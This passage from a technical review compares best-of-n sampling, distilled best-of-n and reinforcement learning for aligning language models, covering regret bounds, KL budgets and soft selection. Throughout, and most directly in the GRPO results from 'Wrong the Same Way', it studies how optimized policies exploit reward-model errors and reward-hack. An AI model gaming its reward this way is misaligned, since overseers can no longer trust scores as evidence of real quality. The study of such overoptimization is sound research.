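They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model roughly followed a bell curve, as did the Pythia model's scores for random strings of tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. Because sampling rarely finds extremes, the researchers also searched directly for token sequences with high scores. The highest-scoring sequence they found was only 1.9 points above the chat model's average, and that model was almost incapable of producing it. A policy that returned this sequence 1% of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02,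 with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model.

This evidence is reassuring about those two models, but it comes from small 2023 reward models and a single search method. The tests also measured the tail of r, and a light tail in r suggests, but does not prove, that the error is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues expect that future sources of reward may have heavy-tailed errors, because heavy tails are common elsewhere. They also note that their low-KL policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that training might find others.

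### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

In 2024, three groups trained models to match the best-of-n distribution while drawing only one sample per prompt. Their experiments are relevant to the comparison between best-of-n and reinforcement learning because they change the training objective but still train a network.

Gui and colleagues drew eight responses per prompt from a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, then trained it on the best and worst of each eight. Imitating only the best responses used the data inefficiently and improved the model only slightly. They therefore added a second loss, which pushes the log ratio between the best and worst response to the value it would have under best-of-n. In theory, this log ratio should rise by 18.2 on average for n = 8. Because n determines the target, there is no penalty strength to tune. On dialogue and summarization, their method,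 BoNBoN, gave a much better tradeoff between win rate and KL than DPO and IPO, two common methods that learn directly from preference pairs. At similar win rates, DPO and IPO sometimes nearly doubled the length of the responses.

The experiment didn't include reinforcement learning, so it can't settle that comparison. It also couldn't detect overoptimization, because the same off-the-shelf reward model supplied the preference labels and scored the results. But Gui and colleagues observed that the estimated KL often failed to reflect large changes in response length, which matters for any comparison at equal KL. They warn that policies with the same KL can behave in radically different ways, and that KL is very hard to estimate from a limited sample.

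Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, ran the cleanest comparison of the three. They trained both policies with PPO and changed only the objective. One policy maximized the raw reward minus a KL penalty. The other minimized its KL divergence from the best-of-n distribution, which is roughly the same as maximizing (n − 1) times the log rank minus the KL from the reference policy. Here n only controls the strength of the optimization, so a larger n needs no extra samples. The method does need to estimate each response's rank, and about 250 reference responses per prompt were enough for a stable estimate.

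In the first task, a GPT-2 model wrote movie reviews and a classifier scored how positive they were. The researchers trained each method at many strengths and recorded which runs lay on the Pareto front, meaning that no other trained policy did better on both reward and KL. These were the shares of the front:

| Training method | Front for win rate and KL | Front for average reward and KL |
|---|---|---|
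| PPO with the best-of-n objective | 50% | 50% |
| PPO with the raw reward | 4% | 33% |
| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

Actual best-of-n sampling did better than all four. Amini and colleagues calculated its KL with the standard formula, which gives an upper bound, so its true advantage is at least as large as measured.

The second task was summarization, with a 2.8-billion-parameter reward model for training and a separate 6.9-billion-parameter one for evaluation. The experiment used n = 100 and a penalty of 0.05 for ordinary PPO, treating the two settings as equivalent. The policy trained with the best-of-n objective had clearly higher win rates than ordinary PPO at sampling temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5, and similar ones at 0.75 and 1. Best-of-n sampling was again the best at every temperature. These results are better evidence about true quality than the movie-review results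 because a separate model did the evaluation, though two reward models from the same family probably share errors. The policies also weren't compared at matched KL.

Sessa and colleagues at Google DeepMind worked with larger models and avoided choosing n in advance. Applying best-of-2 to a best-of-2 policy gives best-of-4, and ten rounds give best-of-1,024. Their algorithm, J-BOND, therefore trains the policy toward the best-of-2 version of an "anchor", a slowly moving average of the policy's past weights. Each step needs one response from the policy and two from the anchor. The policy's response receives a penalty of log 16 if it scores below both anchor responses, and no penalty otherwise. A response of median quality scores below both anchor responses a quarter of the time, so its average penalty is log 2, the same as under the log-rank reward.

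On Gemma 7B, J-BOND reached a higher reward at a given KL than REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, at all four penalty strengths tested (0.001 to 1). But this reward is the score of the reward model used in training, so the result is evidence about r, not r*. Google also used J-BOND to train the released Gemma 1.1 models.

Distillation weakens the n-fold limit in two ways. A trained network only approximates its target, so it can give some rare response more than n times its original probability. Repeated rounds also raise the limit. After 20 rounds of perfect best-of-2 distillation, the policy would match best-of-1,048,576, and a top-ranked flaw with a base probability of one in a million would appear in 65% of answers. Ordinary best-of-n would take too much compute for most operators to draw that many samples, but distillation removes this obstacle, so someone has to decide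 when to stop.

### Target, scale or training path

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning could differ at equal KL for three reasons. They might have different target distributions, the scale of the reward might matter, or training might fail to reach its target.

The first two are nearly the same. Both ideal policies tilt the reference policy, and they differ only in whether the exponent contains r or log u. This choice affects rare, overrated responses, as the table of flawed responses shows, and how the KL is divided among prompts. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 on one prompt and 2 on another. With β = 1, the ideal tilted policy has a KL of 0.125 nats on the first prompt and 2 nats on the second. Best-of-n has the same KL on both, apart from the effect of repeats. Two policies with the same average KL can therefore optimize individual prompts to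 very different degrees. The tilted policy optimizes hardest where scores vary most, whether or not the variation reflects real quality.

Experiments since 2020 have repeatedly found that best-of-n gets more proxy reward per nat than reinforcement learning, as Beirami and colleagues note. The difference in targets can't explain this, though it is one of the main findings. By definition, the ideal tilted policy has the highest average proxy reward possible at its KL, so if training reached that target, best-of-n could at most equal reinforcement learning. The extra nats that reinforcement learning uses must therefore come from the training path.

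In the J-BOND experiments, Sessa and colleagues trained Gemma 7B twice toward best-of-2 targets, once with a smoothly moving anchor and once with an anchor updated every 50 steps. The average reward rose the same way in both runs, but the KL was significantly lower with the smooth anchor. The runs used the same reward model and nearly the same objective, yet the anchor's update schedule changed the number of nats needed to reach the same score.

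The scale of the reward can also affect the path of optimization. At every KL, the ideal policy for the raw score should have a higher average reward than the ideal best-of-n policy. But in the experiment with movie reviews, PPO reached the front more often with the best-of-n objective, even on average reward. This is probably because the rank-based objective is easier to optimize. Amini and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning algorithms are notoriously sensitive to the scale of the reward, and ranks have the same scale on every prompt.

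Training can also spread a trick that earns reward on one prompt to other prompts, because the network uses the same weights for all of them, whereas best-of-n selects separately for each. No calculation for a single prompt can capture this effect. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) measured it on tasks where a checker accepts or rejects each answer, comparing training with a filter that keeps accepted answers in the proportions in which the original model produces them. With GRPO, a popular algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt, the share of reward hacks ranged across conditions from 10 percentage points below the filter's to 66 points above it. With plain gradient descent under the least favorable conditions, every accepted answer was a hack and accuracy fell to zero. Policies trained separately for each prompt never hacked more than the original model.

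A KL penalty made the trained policy behave more like the filter, whether that helped or hurt. Where training had reduced hacking, a penalty of 0.3 removed that benefit and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. These results concern accept-or-reject checkers rather than learned reward models, but weight sharing works the same way for both. They also support one side of the 2022 dispute over whether filtering is safer than training, by showing that it can be but that training is sometimes safer.

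The best-supported explanation is that reinforcement learning uses more KL to reach a given proxy reward because of its training path, while the reward's scale determines how exposed each method is to extreme errors. How much each factor contributes to the difference in true reward is unknown. To find out, researchers would need to compare best-of-n, a policy trained to imitate it, and a policy trained on the raw reward, all at the same measured KL and with a separate judge of quality.

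No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to run best-of-n and reinforcement learning at matched KL on current models. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) comes closest. It uses a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model but compares best-of-n with tilting instead of a trained policy, so its experiment can test the effect of the target but not the effect of the training path.

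## 2025 to 2026: how reward model error limits the useful n

The near-optimality proof by Gui and colleagues doesn't cover the usual case, in which r selects the response and r* judges it. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), Huang, Block and colleagues proved that best-of-n can then do worse than another algorithm that uses the same reward model, even when n is well chosen. Ved Sriraman and Block replied in March 2026, in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, that no algorithm can do much better than a well-tuned best-of-n if win rate is the goal. The two results are compatible because the papers define quality and error differently.

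### Regret, coverage and squared error

Huang and colleagues judge an algorithm against a better policy π*, called the comparator, which could be one that always answers correctly. Regret is the shortfall in average true reward:

regret = average r* under π* − average r* under the algorithm's policy.

They consider one prompt at a time and assume bounded rewards. The formulas below use a range of 0 to 1. The reward model's error, ε, is the root mean square of r − r* over responses from the reference policy, so it measures error on ordinary responses rather than on the unusual ones that best-of-n returns.

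The remaining quantity is coverage, which describes how readily the reference policy produces the comparator's responses:

C = average of π*(y)/π_ref(y), over responses y drawn from π*.

A small C is good. If 5% of the reference policy's responses are correct and the comparator picks evenly among those, every ratio is 20 and so is C. Uniform coverage (C∞) is a stricter measure, defined as the largest ratio over all responses. It is also 20 here, but the two can differ widely. Suppose a comparator takes 99% of its responses from a group that makes up 9.8% of the reference policy's output, and the other 1% from a group that makes up 0.001%. Then C is still 20, but C∞ is 1,000.

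KL divergence averages the logarithm of such a ratio, while C averages the ratio itself, so C rises far more when a policy makes rare responses much more common. For best-of-64, C is about 32. The policy from the earlier calculation that returned a one-in-a-million flaw 27% of the time had the same KL as best-of-64, but its C is over 70,000.

### One term falls with n and the other rises

For best-of-n, Huang and colleagues proved that, up to a constant factor and once n is large enough,

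regret ≤ C · log(1/ε) / n + ε√n.

The falling term is the loss from not finding good enough responses. Someone who knew π* could accept each draw with a probability proportional to π*(y)/π_ref(y). With enough draws, the accepted response would be almost a sample from π*. Best-of-n, given the same draws, returns a response with at least as high a proxy reward. It can therefore fall short in this way only when n draws are too few to imitate π*, which becomes less likely as n grows.

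The rising term bounds the reward model's average error on the responses that best-of-n selects. Best-of-n multiplies each response's probability by some factor w, so this average error equals the average of w · |r − r*| under the reference policy. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, that is at most ε times the square root of the average of w². Since w averages 1 and never exceeds n, the average of w² is at most n, so the bound is ε√n.

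Errors can be almost this damaging. Suppose that r is accurate except that it overrates the one response in 1,000 that has a certain flaw. It overrates these responses by 0.32, just enough to rank them above all others. The root mean square error is only 0.01. Best-of-10 returns a flawed response 1% of the time, but best-of-1,000 does so 63% of the time and loses 0.2 of average true reward.

The following values are for C = 20 and ε = 0.01, with the unknown constants set to 1, so only the shape is meaningful:

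| n | Falling term | Rising term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 1.02 |
| 300 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| 700 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| 3,000 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

Setting the slope of the sum to zero gives

n = (2C · log(1/ε) / ε)^(2/3).

A better reward model therefore justifies a larger n, but not in proportion. Cutting ε tenfold multiplies the best n by about 4.6, or somewhat more if the logarithm is included, and divides the regret by roughly the same factor.

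That improvement is slower than it could be. Huang and colleagues also proved that for every algorithm there is a case where regret is at least ¼ · √C · ε, because more computation can't recover information the reward model lacks. This lower bound falls in proportion to ε, while the regret of best-of-n falls only as ε^(2/3). A better proof couldn't close the gap, because for every n there is a case with good coverage in which best-of-n has a regret of about ε^(2/3) or more. Knowing C and ε exactly therefore wouldn't help an operator avoid it. They attribute the problem to using n both to find good responses and to limit how far selection can go.

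The gap disappears when uniform coverage is good, because the falling term becomes e^(−n/C∞), which shrinks much faster. With C∞ = 20 and ε = 0.01, the sum falls to 0.11 at an n of about 92, and tuned best-of-n comes within a logarithmic factor of the limit.

### Penalizing rare responses more strongly

To separate the two roles of n, Huang and colleagues designed the InferenceTimePessimism algorithm. Its target is the policy that maximizes average r minus β times the chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. This divergence is half the amount by which the policy's coverage coefficient exceeds 1. The penalty is suitable because a policy's average error is at most ε times the square root of that coefficient. A KL penalty controls the coefficient much less tightly, as the one-in-a-million flaw illustrates.

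The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw n responses from the reference policy and score them with r.
2. Find the cutoff λ at which the average of max(r − λ, 0) over the n responses equals β.
3. Take responses one at a time and accept each with probability (r − λ)/(R − λ), where R is the highest possible score. Never accept a response that scores below λ.
4. Return the first accepted response. If there is none, return a fresh draw.

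In the theoretical version, step 3 uses a second batch of draws, but the researchers reused the first batch in their experiments. When no response passed, they used best-of-n instead.

Suppose each of the four invented answers about the moons of Mars makes up a quarter of the reference policy's output, and β is 0.5. The cutoff is then 0.65, which rules out "Two." and "One, Phobos." The algorithm returns "Two, Phobos and Deimos." 37.5% of the time and the polished paragraph with the nonexistent moon 62.5% of the time, for an average true reward of 0.50. Best-of-n with a large n returns the polished paragraph almost every time and averages 0.20. The cutoff algorithm does the same when β is 0.1, and it averages 0.55 when β is 1.

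These averages stay the same however many responses the system draws, because n only determines how accurately the algorithm imitates a target that β has fixed. The target never makes a response more than about 1 + R/β times as probable as before, whereas best-of-n can make it n times as probable. For any β, once n exceeds roughly 1/β times a logarithmic factor, the regret is at most about

√C · ε + βC + ε²/β.

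At β = ε/√C all three terms are equal, and the regret matches the √C · ε limit. The guarantee is a lower bound on quality, so if the algorithm starts out above the bound, its quality can still decline toward it as n grows.

The chi-squared penalty also makes the target easier to sample from. Exponential tilting can raise some probabilities by a factor that grows like e^(1/β), so rejection sampling at β = 0.1 could take more than 22,000 draws, compared with a few dozen for the chi-squared version. Reaching the best possible regret takes somewhat more draws than tuned best-of-n, about 1/ε instead of ε^(−2/3), but Huang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can reach it with far fewer.

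An operator can therefore set n as high as compute allows, but must still choose β. The ideal β depends on C and ε, which are unknown. A β that is too small allows the same overoptimization as an n that is too large.

### The algorithm on math and chemistry questions

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on grade-school math problems (GSM8K), 512 harder problems from MATH, and college math and chemistry questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU. They drew about 20,000 responses per question from each of several small open models and ran each method on 50 random subsets. The main comparison used n = 8,192, or 8 nats by the standard formula. For the language model Mistral-7B on GSM8K, these were the changes in accuracy relative to a single response:

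| Reward model (parameters) | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −12.1% | +4.2% |
| Gemma-based (2 billion) | +22.5% | +25.4% |
| Llama-based (3 billion) | +58.3% | +57.3% |
| ArmoRM (8 billion) | +63.7% | +53.2% |

InferenceTimePessimism scored higher than best-of-8,192 in 28 of 44 combinations of task, language model and reward model, lower in 15, and the same in one. It scored higher in 20 of the 22 combinations with the two smaller reward models, but best-of-8,192 scored higher in 14 of the 22 with the two larger ones. Many of the differences are within the margin of error. Best-of-8,192 scored lower than a single response in 9 of the 11 combinations with the OASST reward model, and in none with the other three.

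This comparison favors the new algorithm, because the researchers picked the best β for it but fixed n for best-of-n. They report that best-of-n performs about as well when n is properly tuned. Their theory predicts this. Answers to these questions are either right or wrong, so if the comparator picks evenly among the right answers, C and C∞ are equal and tuned best-of-n is close to optimal.

They also looked closely at one GSM8K question. ArmoRM gave its highest score to a right answer, so a large n could only help. They acknowledge that their algorithm may be too cautious in such cases.

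### Counting wins instead of averaging rewards

Sriraman and Block argue that average true reward is often the wrong goal. Reward models learn from comparisons, and nobody observes the values of r*, so it is unclear whether they mean anything beyond the order they imply. Squared error has a related problem, because doubling all of a reward model's scores changes ε but doesn't change which response best-of-n selects.

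They therefore measure regret in win rate against the reference policy, with r* as the judge. In the earlier theory, the win rate of n/(n + 1) is judged by the proxy reward. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) points out that best-of-n can reach that proxy win rate while its regret in true reward grows like ε√n.

They replace squared error with pairwise error, η, the probability that r and r* disagree about which of two random responses from the reference policy is better. A case where only one of r and r* gives a tie counts as half a disagreement. They also replace C with the excess mass E(M), the part of the comparator's probability that lies above M times the reference policy's. The comparator with C∞ = 1,000 has an excess mass of only about 0.01 at M = 11, because its extreme ratios apply to 1% of its responses.

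With these definitions, their bound for best-of-n is, up to a constant factor,

win-rate regret ≤ n · η · log(1/η) + E(n / log(1/η)).

Here too, one term rises with n and the other falls. The rising term follows from the n-fold limit. If r and r* disagree on a fraction η of ordinary pairs, they disagree on at most a fraction n · η of pairs in which one response is a best-of-n winner.

An operator would set n where the two terms balance. Excess mass is at most about C/M, so, ignoring logarithms, the terms balance at n = √(C/η), where the regret is about √(Cη). With C = 20 and η = 0.001, n is about 140 and the regret is about 0.14.

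Sriraman and Block also proved that no algorithm can do better in the worst case by more than a logarithmic factor. Suppose the reward model gives every response the same score, but only a small set of responses is good. Any algorithm will at most double the probability of some set, and the good responses may be exactly that set. A comparator chosen to favor the good responses can make them M times as probable. The number of samples is also close to the minimum, since even with a perfect reward model, any algorithm needs roughly M draws to match a comparator that makes responses up to M times as probable.

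The two papers reach different conclusions partly because they measure error differently. A limit on squared error allows either rare large errors or more frequent small ones, and the worst case for best-of-n has whichever size does the most harm at the chosen n. Pairwise error counts every reversed pair equally, so it allows no such trade-off between size and frequency. With ε² and η both equal to 0.0001, the rising term at n = 100 is 0.1 under squared error but 0.01 under pairwise error, before the logarithm.

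Win rate also differs little between very good and exceptional responses. A random response from the true top 1% has a win rate of 99.5%, and one from the top 0.01% has a win rate of 99.995%. The second may be far more valuable, but its win rate is only about half a percentage point higher.

### A random pick from the top fraction

Best-of-n can still overoptimize under the win-rate measure, because n · η grows with n. Sriraman and Block therefore propose a variant that penalizes excess mass. Its ideal policy returns a random response from the top 1/M of the reference policy's output, ranked by r. In practice, the system draws n responses, keeps the n/M highest-scoring ones (rounded up), and returns one of them at random.

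When n is no larger than M, the system keeps one response, so the variant is the same as best-of-n. Beyond that point, more draws only locate the top 1/M more precisely. With M = 64, the proxy win rate is 98.5% at n = 64 and 99.1% at n = 640, and it levels off at 99.2%. The KL can't exceed log 64, or 4.16 nats, whereas for best-of-640 the standard formula gives 5.46. The regret is at most about

E(M) + M · η + 1/n,

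which doesn't grow with n.

This method is close to the threshold sampling that Beirami and colleagues analyzed, but its threshold is a rank instead of a score, so selection is equally strong on every prompt. It needs a well-chosen M but no cutoff calculation or accept-and-reject step. Sriraman and Block also consider it simpler than soft best-of-n, though they expect ordinary best-of-n to remain dominant where protection from a large n isn't needed.

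They also proved that InferenceTimePessimism can have a win-rate regret any number of times larger than this variant's, even when each uses its best setting. Their proof uses a prompt with three kinds of response, and the following numbers fit their construction:

| Kind of response | Share of reference output | r | r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Excellent | 1.99% | 0.01 | 1 |
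| Flawed | 0.01% | 1 | 0 |

Picking at random from the top 2% returns a flawed response 0.5% of the time. InferenceTimePessimism weights responses by how far their scores exceed a cutoff. At the best β the cutoff is 0, which gives a flawed response 100 times the weight of an excellent one, so the algorithm returns a flawed response a third of the time. A smaller β increases the relative weight of flawed responses, and a larger one makes the algorithm return some ordinary responses too. InferenceTimePessimism's win rate is 33 percentage points below that of a policy that always gives excellent responses, while the top-fraction rule's is half a point below. If excellent responses scored 0.9 instead of 0.01, InferenceTimePessimism would do nearly as well as the top-fraction rule, whose results would not change because the responses would be ranked in the same order.

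The example doesn't violate the guarantee for InferenceTimePessimism, because the reward model r has a root mean square error of about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the guarantee allows any regret when the error is that large. Most of the error comes from r rating ordinary responses far too low. r still orders responses well, which makes it good by one paper's standard, but its values are too inaccurate for it to be good by the other's.

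### Which assumptions decide the matter

| | Average true reward | Win rate judged by r* |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of reward model error | Squared error | Share of pairs in the wrong order |
| Measure of coverage | Average probability ratio | Probability above M times the reference |
| Tuned best-of-n | Can fall short, unless the largest ratio is small | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |
| Best-of-n with n too large | Can overoptimize | Can overoptimize |
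| Method with a guarantee that holds as n grows | Chi-squared penalty | Random pick from the top 1/M |

A reward model can have a small pairwise error and a large squared error, or the reverse. If its scores are ten times the true reward, it orders every pair correctly but has a large squared error. If most responses are almost equally good, tiny random errors can scramble their order while the squared error stays close to zero. Sriraman and Block also show that a small pairwise error does not limit regret in average true reward when rewards are unbounded. Their result is therefore of little use to someone worried about rare responses that are far worse than a typical bad one, such as dangerous medical advice, which win rate counts the same as any other loss.

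When every answer is either right or wrong, win rate and average reward are equivalent, and both papers find tuned best-of-n close to optimal. They disagree only about answers that vary in quality by degree, such as essays or advice, and there is little evidence on those. The reply relies on mathematics and on the earlier experiments, in which tuned best-of-n did well, but those experiments used right-or-wrong questions. Huang and colleagues ran one small test on open-ended instructions, with 128 prompts and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and the results were too noisy to show which method was better.

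The win-rate result also depends on the opponent. Many benchmarks compare a model's answers with those of a stronger model, not with its own unselected ones. Sriraman and Block extend their bounds to this case, but the error term grows by a factor of L, the largest ratio of the opponent's probability for a response to the reference policy's. A much stronger model may often write answers that the reference policy would almost never produce, which could make L too large for the bound to be useful.

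Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, keep average reward as the goal but argue that the better method depends on how the proxy scores are distributed for each prompt. In their analysis, best-of-n is better when high scores are rare, and a cautious rule like the chi-squared one is better when many responses score near the maximum, which they call a heavy tail. They object that the earlier bound depends mostly on C and does not account for this distribution. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) replaces the single score with a model that predicts which of two responses people would prefer. The goal is a mix of the n samples that no alternative would beat more than half the time. The shortfall from that goal is at most proportional to the preference model's error times a uniform measure of coverage.

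The bounds describe worst cases, in which the reward model's errors fall on the very answers that selection favors, so an operator can't simply take a value of n from them. If a reward model puts 10% of pairs in the wrong order (η = 0.1), a modest error rate for a model trained on noisy human judgments, n · η reaches 1 at n = 10. The win-rate bound is then uninformative, because a win rate can't drop by more than 1. With a root mean square error of 0.1, the bound on average reward becomes uninformative at n = 100. With real reward models, answers often keep improving well beyond these values of n, as they did with ArmoRM at n = 8,192.

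According to both papers, best-of-n can overoptimize when n is too large, and both remedies require choosing another number, β or M, instead of n. The right value depends on the reward model's error and on coverage, which vary from prompt to prompt. Huang and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to know where the decline begins for a particular prompt, so in practice operators must estimate a good n from data.

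## 2025 to 2026: soft and penalized versions of best-of-n

Like the chi-squared rule and the random pick from the top 1/M, soft best-of-n stops selection from getting more extreme as n grows, but it is simpler. Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues introduced it under that name in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*. It draws n responses, scores them, and picks one at random, with better odds for higher scores. Other methods still pick the top-scoring response but change how the score is calculated.

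### A weighted lottery among the n responses

Soft best-of-n returns response yᵢ with probability

exp(r(yᵢ)/λ) / Σⱼ exp(r(yⱼ)/λ).

The temperature λ sets how much a lead in the score counts. Suppose four responses have proxy rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 5. Their chances of selection are:

| λ | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 99.7% |
| 1 | 0.6% | 1.7% | 4.6% | 93.0% |
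| 3 | 10.4% | 14.5% | 20.2% | 54.9% |
| 10 | 20.1% | 22.2% | 24.5% | 33.1% |

At λ = 1 the weights are 1, 2.7, 7.4 and 148, so the top response is chosen about 93% of the time, compared with about 55% at λ = 3.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, point out an equivalent procedure that adds independent Gumbel noise, multiplied by λ, to each score and returns the response with the highest total. The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.3λ. It contains no information about quality, so it can improve the result only by making selection less aggressive.

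Lowering n also makes selection less aggressive, and sometimes works better than soft selection. With the four invented answers about the moons of Mars, a random pick has an average true reward of 0.525. Soft selection among all four never averages above 0.53 at any λ, because the polished paragraph with the nonexistent moon is always the most likely to be selected. Best-of-2 on the same answers averages 0.57.

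### When λ takes over from n

As λ approaches zero, soft best-of-n becomes ordinary best-of-n. As λ grows, the choice among samples becomes uniform and the system returns to the reference policy. The third limit, where λ stays fixed while n grows, matters most for the budget. Soft best-of-n then approaches exponential tilting, the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of λ per nat. Once n is large, more samples only bring the system closer to this fixed target, and λ determines how far the policy moves.

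Verdun and colleagues proved how fast this happens. The KL divergence from the tilted policy to soft best-of-n, with the expectation taken under the tilted policy, is at most

log(1 + V/n),

where V is the variance of exp(r/λ) under the reference policy divided by the square of its mean. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and they showed that no faster rate holds in general. The proof assumes finitely many possible responses. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, V is at most sinh²(1/(2λ)), which gives a guarantee that needs no knowledge of the score distribution. The number of samples that ensures a divergence of at most 0.1 nats is then:

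| λ | Sufficient n |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14 |
| 0.2 | 367 |
| 0.1 | about 55,000 |

Equivalently, λ must be at least 1/log(1 + 4nε) for a divergence of at most ε. With 64 samples and ε = 0.1, λ must be at least about 0.3. The guarantee is very conservative for small λ because it holds even for the worst possible distribution of scores.

A corresponding result holds for the average proxy reward, which falls short of the tilted policy's by a fraction of at most m/(m + n), where m + 1 is the largest factor by which tilting could multiply any response's probability. This too requires scores between 0 and 1. Both results concern only r, so a system can match the tilted policy perfectly and still return bad answers if the tilted policy favors them.

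Verdun and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a model that has three possible responses, with probabilities of 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 has an average reward of 0.24 and a KL of 0.42 nats, while an ideal tilted policy with the same KL averages 0.32. Best-of-4 wastes part of its KL promoting the mediocre middle response, which beats the common bad one. Soft best-of-n comes close to the ideal with many samples and λ of about 0.34. Hard selection gets close only when n is about 50, where its KL is much larger. The earlier proof that best-of-n is nearly optimal doesn't apply here, because it is about win rate and assumes that every response is rare.

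When scores are ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1, 1/λ is almost equivalent to n. For small λ, the KL of the tilted policy is close to log(1/λ) − 1. At λ = 1/64 it is 3.16 nats, compared with 3.17 for best-of-64, and the proxy win rates agree to within a tenth of a percentage point. But by the general bound, soft best-of-n needs about 300 samples to get within 0.1 nats of that tilted policy. An operator could therefore draw nearly five times as many samples for roughly the same result as best-of-64. The benefit is protection against over-optimization if n increases further.

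### How far a soft policy can move

Aminian and colleagues write β for what is λ here turned upside down, so their β equals 1/λ. Their 2025 workshop paper calls β a temperature, and the ICLR 2026 version by Aminian and colleagues corrects this to inverse temperature. A large β in their work means hard selection. (It is also unrelated to the β that earlier stood for a KL penalty, except that tilting with penalty β and tilting with temperature λ are the same operation when β = λ.)

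For scores between 0 and 1, they proved that the KL of soft best-of-n from the reference policy is at most

log[n / (1 + (n − 1) · e^(−1/λ))].

As λ approaches zero, this approaches log n, which is nearly one nat above the standard formula. As n grows without limit, it approaches 1/λ, so at λ = 0.2 the policy can't use more than 5 nats, however many samples are drawn. This cap is loose. If the scores are ranks, the policy levels off at 0.65 nats, about the same as best-of-4.

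Their proof also shows that soft best-of-n can't multiply any single response's probability by more than the expression inside the logarithm, which is below both n and e^(1/λ) when n is above 1. At λ = 0.2, the multiplier is at most 45 for 64 samples, 129 for 1,000 and 148 for any number of samples. Both n and λ therefore limit how much more common a rare flaw can become, and the limit from n still matters when λ is small.

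### When smoothing helps

The following invented example shows when soft selection is better. In the reference policy's output, 94.9% of responses are ordinary, with a true reward of 0.3. Another 5% are excellent, at 0.6, and 0.1% are flawed, at 0.1. The reward model scores the first two kinds correctly but puts the flawed responses on top. In one case it gives them 0.61, barely above the excellent ones, and in the other it gives them 1. The average true rewards are:

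| Method | Flawed responses score 0.61 | Flawed responses score 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Single response | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Best-of-64 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Best-of-10,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Soft best-of-n with unlimited n and the best λ | 0.59 | 0.36 |

With the narrow lead, soft selection beats best-of-n at any n because it gives flawed and excellent responses nearly equal weight, and the excellent ones are 50 times as common. With the wide lead, any λ small enough to separate excellent from ordinary responses gives flawed ones enormous weight, so best-of-n with a modest n protects far better. Hard selection gets the same results in both columns because it uses only the order of the scores, so soft and hard methods can fail on different errors.

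Aminian and colleagues avoid the second problem in their conference version by replacing both r and r* with ranks, which stay the same under any increasing transformation of the scores. With ranks, the bottom row would be about 0.56 in both columns, no better than best-of-64. Much of λ's possible benefit therefore depends on whether the size of a lead in the raw score is meaningful.

Their regret analysis asks the same question in general terms. In the workshop version, with rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall in true reward against a policy that always gives a best response is at most

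D · (1/√p + 1/√p*) + √(2 log(1 + (1/p − 1)/n)) + λ log(1/p*).

Here p is the reference policy's probability of producing a response with the top proxy reward, and p* is its probability of producing one with the top true reward. D measures the reward model's error. For a large λ, D is close to the root mean square error, and as λ approaches zero, D rises to the largest error on any single response. The second term is the loss from having too few samples. The third is the loss from smoothing, since a soft rule is designed to sometimes select a response other than the best one.

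For hard best-of-n the third term disappears, but D is then the largest error. Smoothing has the better bound when the reduction in the first term exceeds λ log(1/p*). That is most likely when the reward model is usually accurate but badly wrong on a few responses. If the reward model makes no errors, D is zero for every λ, and hard selection has the better bound. This bound doesn't grow with n, unlike the one by Huang and colleagues, which contains ε√n.

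The argument compares two upper limits on regret, and the method with the lower limit can still have the higher regret. The limits can also be too high to be informative. In the first column of the table, regret can't exceed 0.6, but the limit is about 18 for hard selection with unlimited n and about 1.4 at its lowest for soft selection. The comparison that Aminian and colleagues work out in full also takes n to infinity, where hard selection is at its worst. The limits don't show whether a tuned λ beats a tuned n, which is what an operator would want to know.

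### Tests of soft selection

In their workshop experiment, Aminian and colleagues sampled answers from a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model to prompts from AttaQ, a dataset for finding safety weaknesses. They selected answers with one of two reward models, either ArmoRM (8 billion parameters), which they considered close to the true reward, or the weaker Beaver (7 billion). GPT-4o then rated the harmlessness of each selected answer from 0 to 2. With Beaver, harmlessness fell at large n, and soft selection reduced the fall.

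This evidence is modest because it covers one small model and one aspect of quality, and a useless refusal could earn the top rating. The instructions to the judge are also inconsistent, since they define ratings of 0, 1 and 2 but then call for a 1, 2 or 3.

*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using a solvable mathematical model. With 50 samples, error is lowest at an intermediate temperature, and the best temperature rises as the judge's preferences diverge from the true ones.

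The most detailed numbers come from robotics. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, had a robot controller propose 75 short sequences of movements at each decision and used a physics simulator to score them. They put deliberate errors into the simulator, so its scores stand in for a flawed reward model. Each setting ran for 600 episodes across 60 tasks. The table gives the share of episodes in which the robot finished the task without breaking a safety rule, with λ as a fraction of the typical spread in scores:

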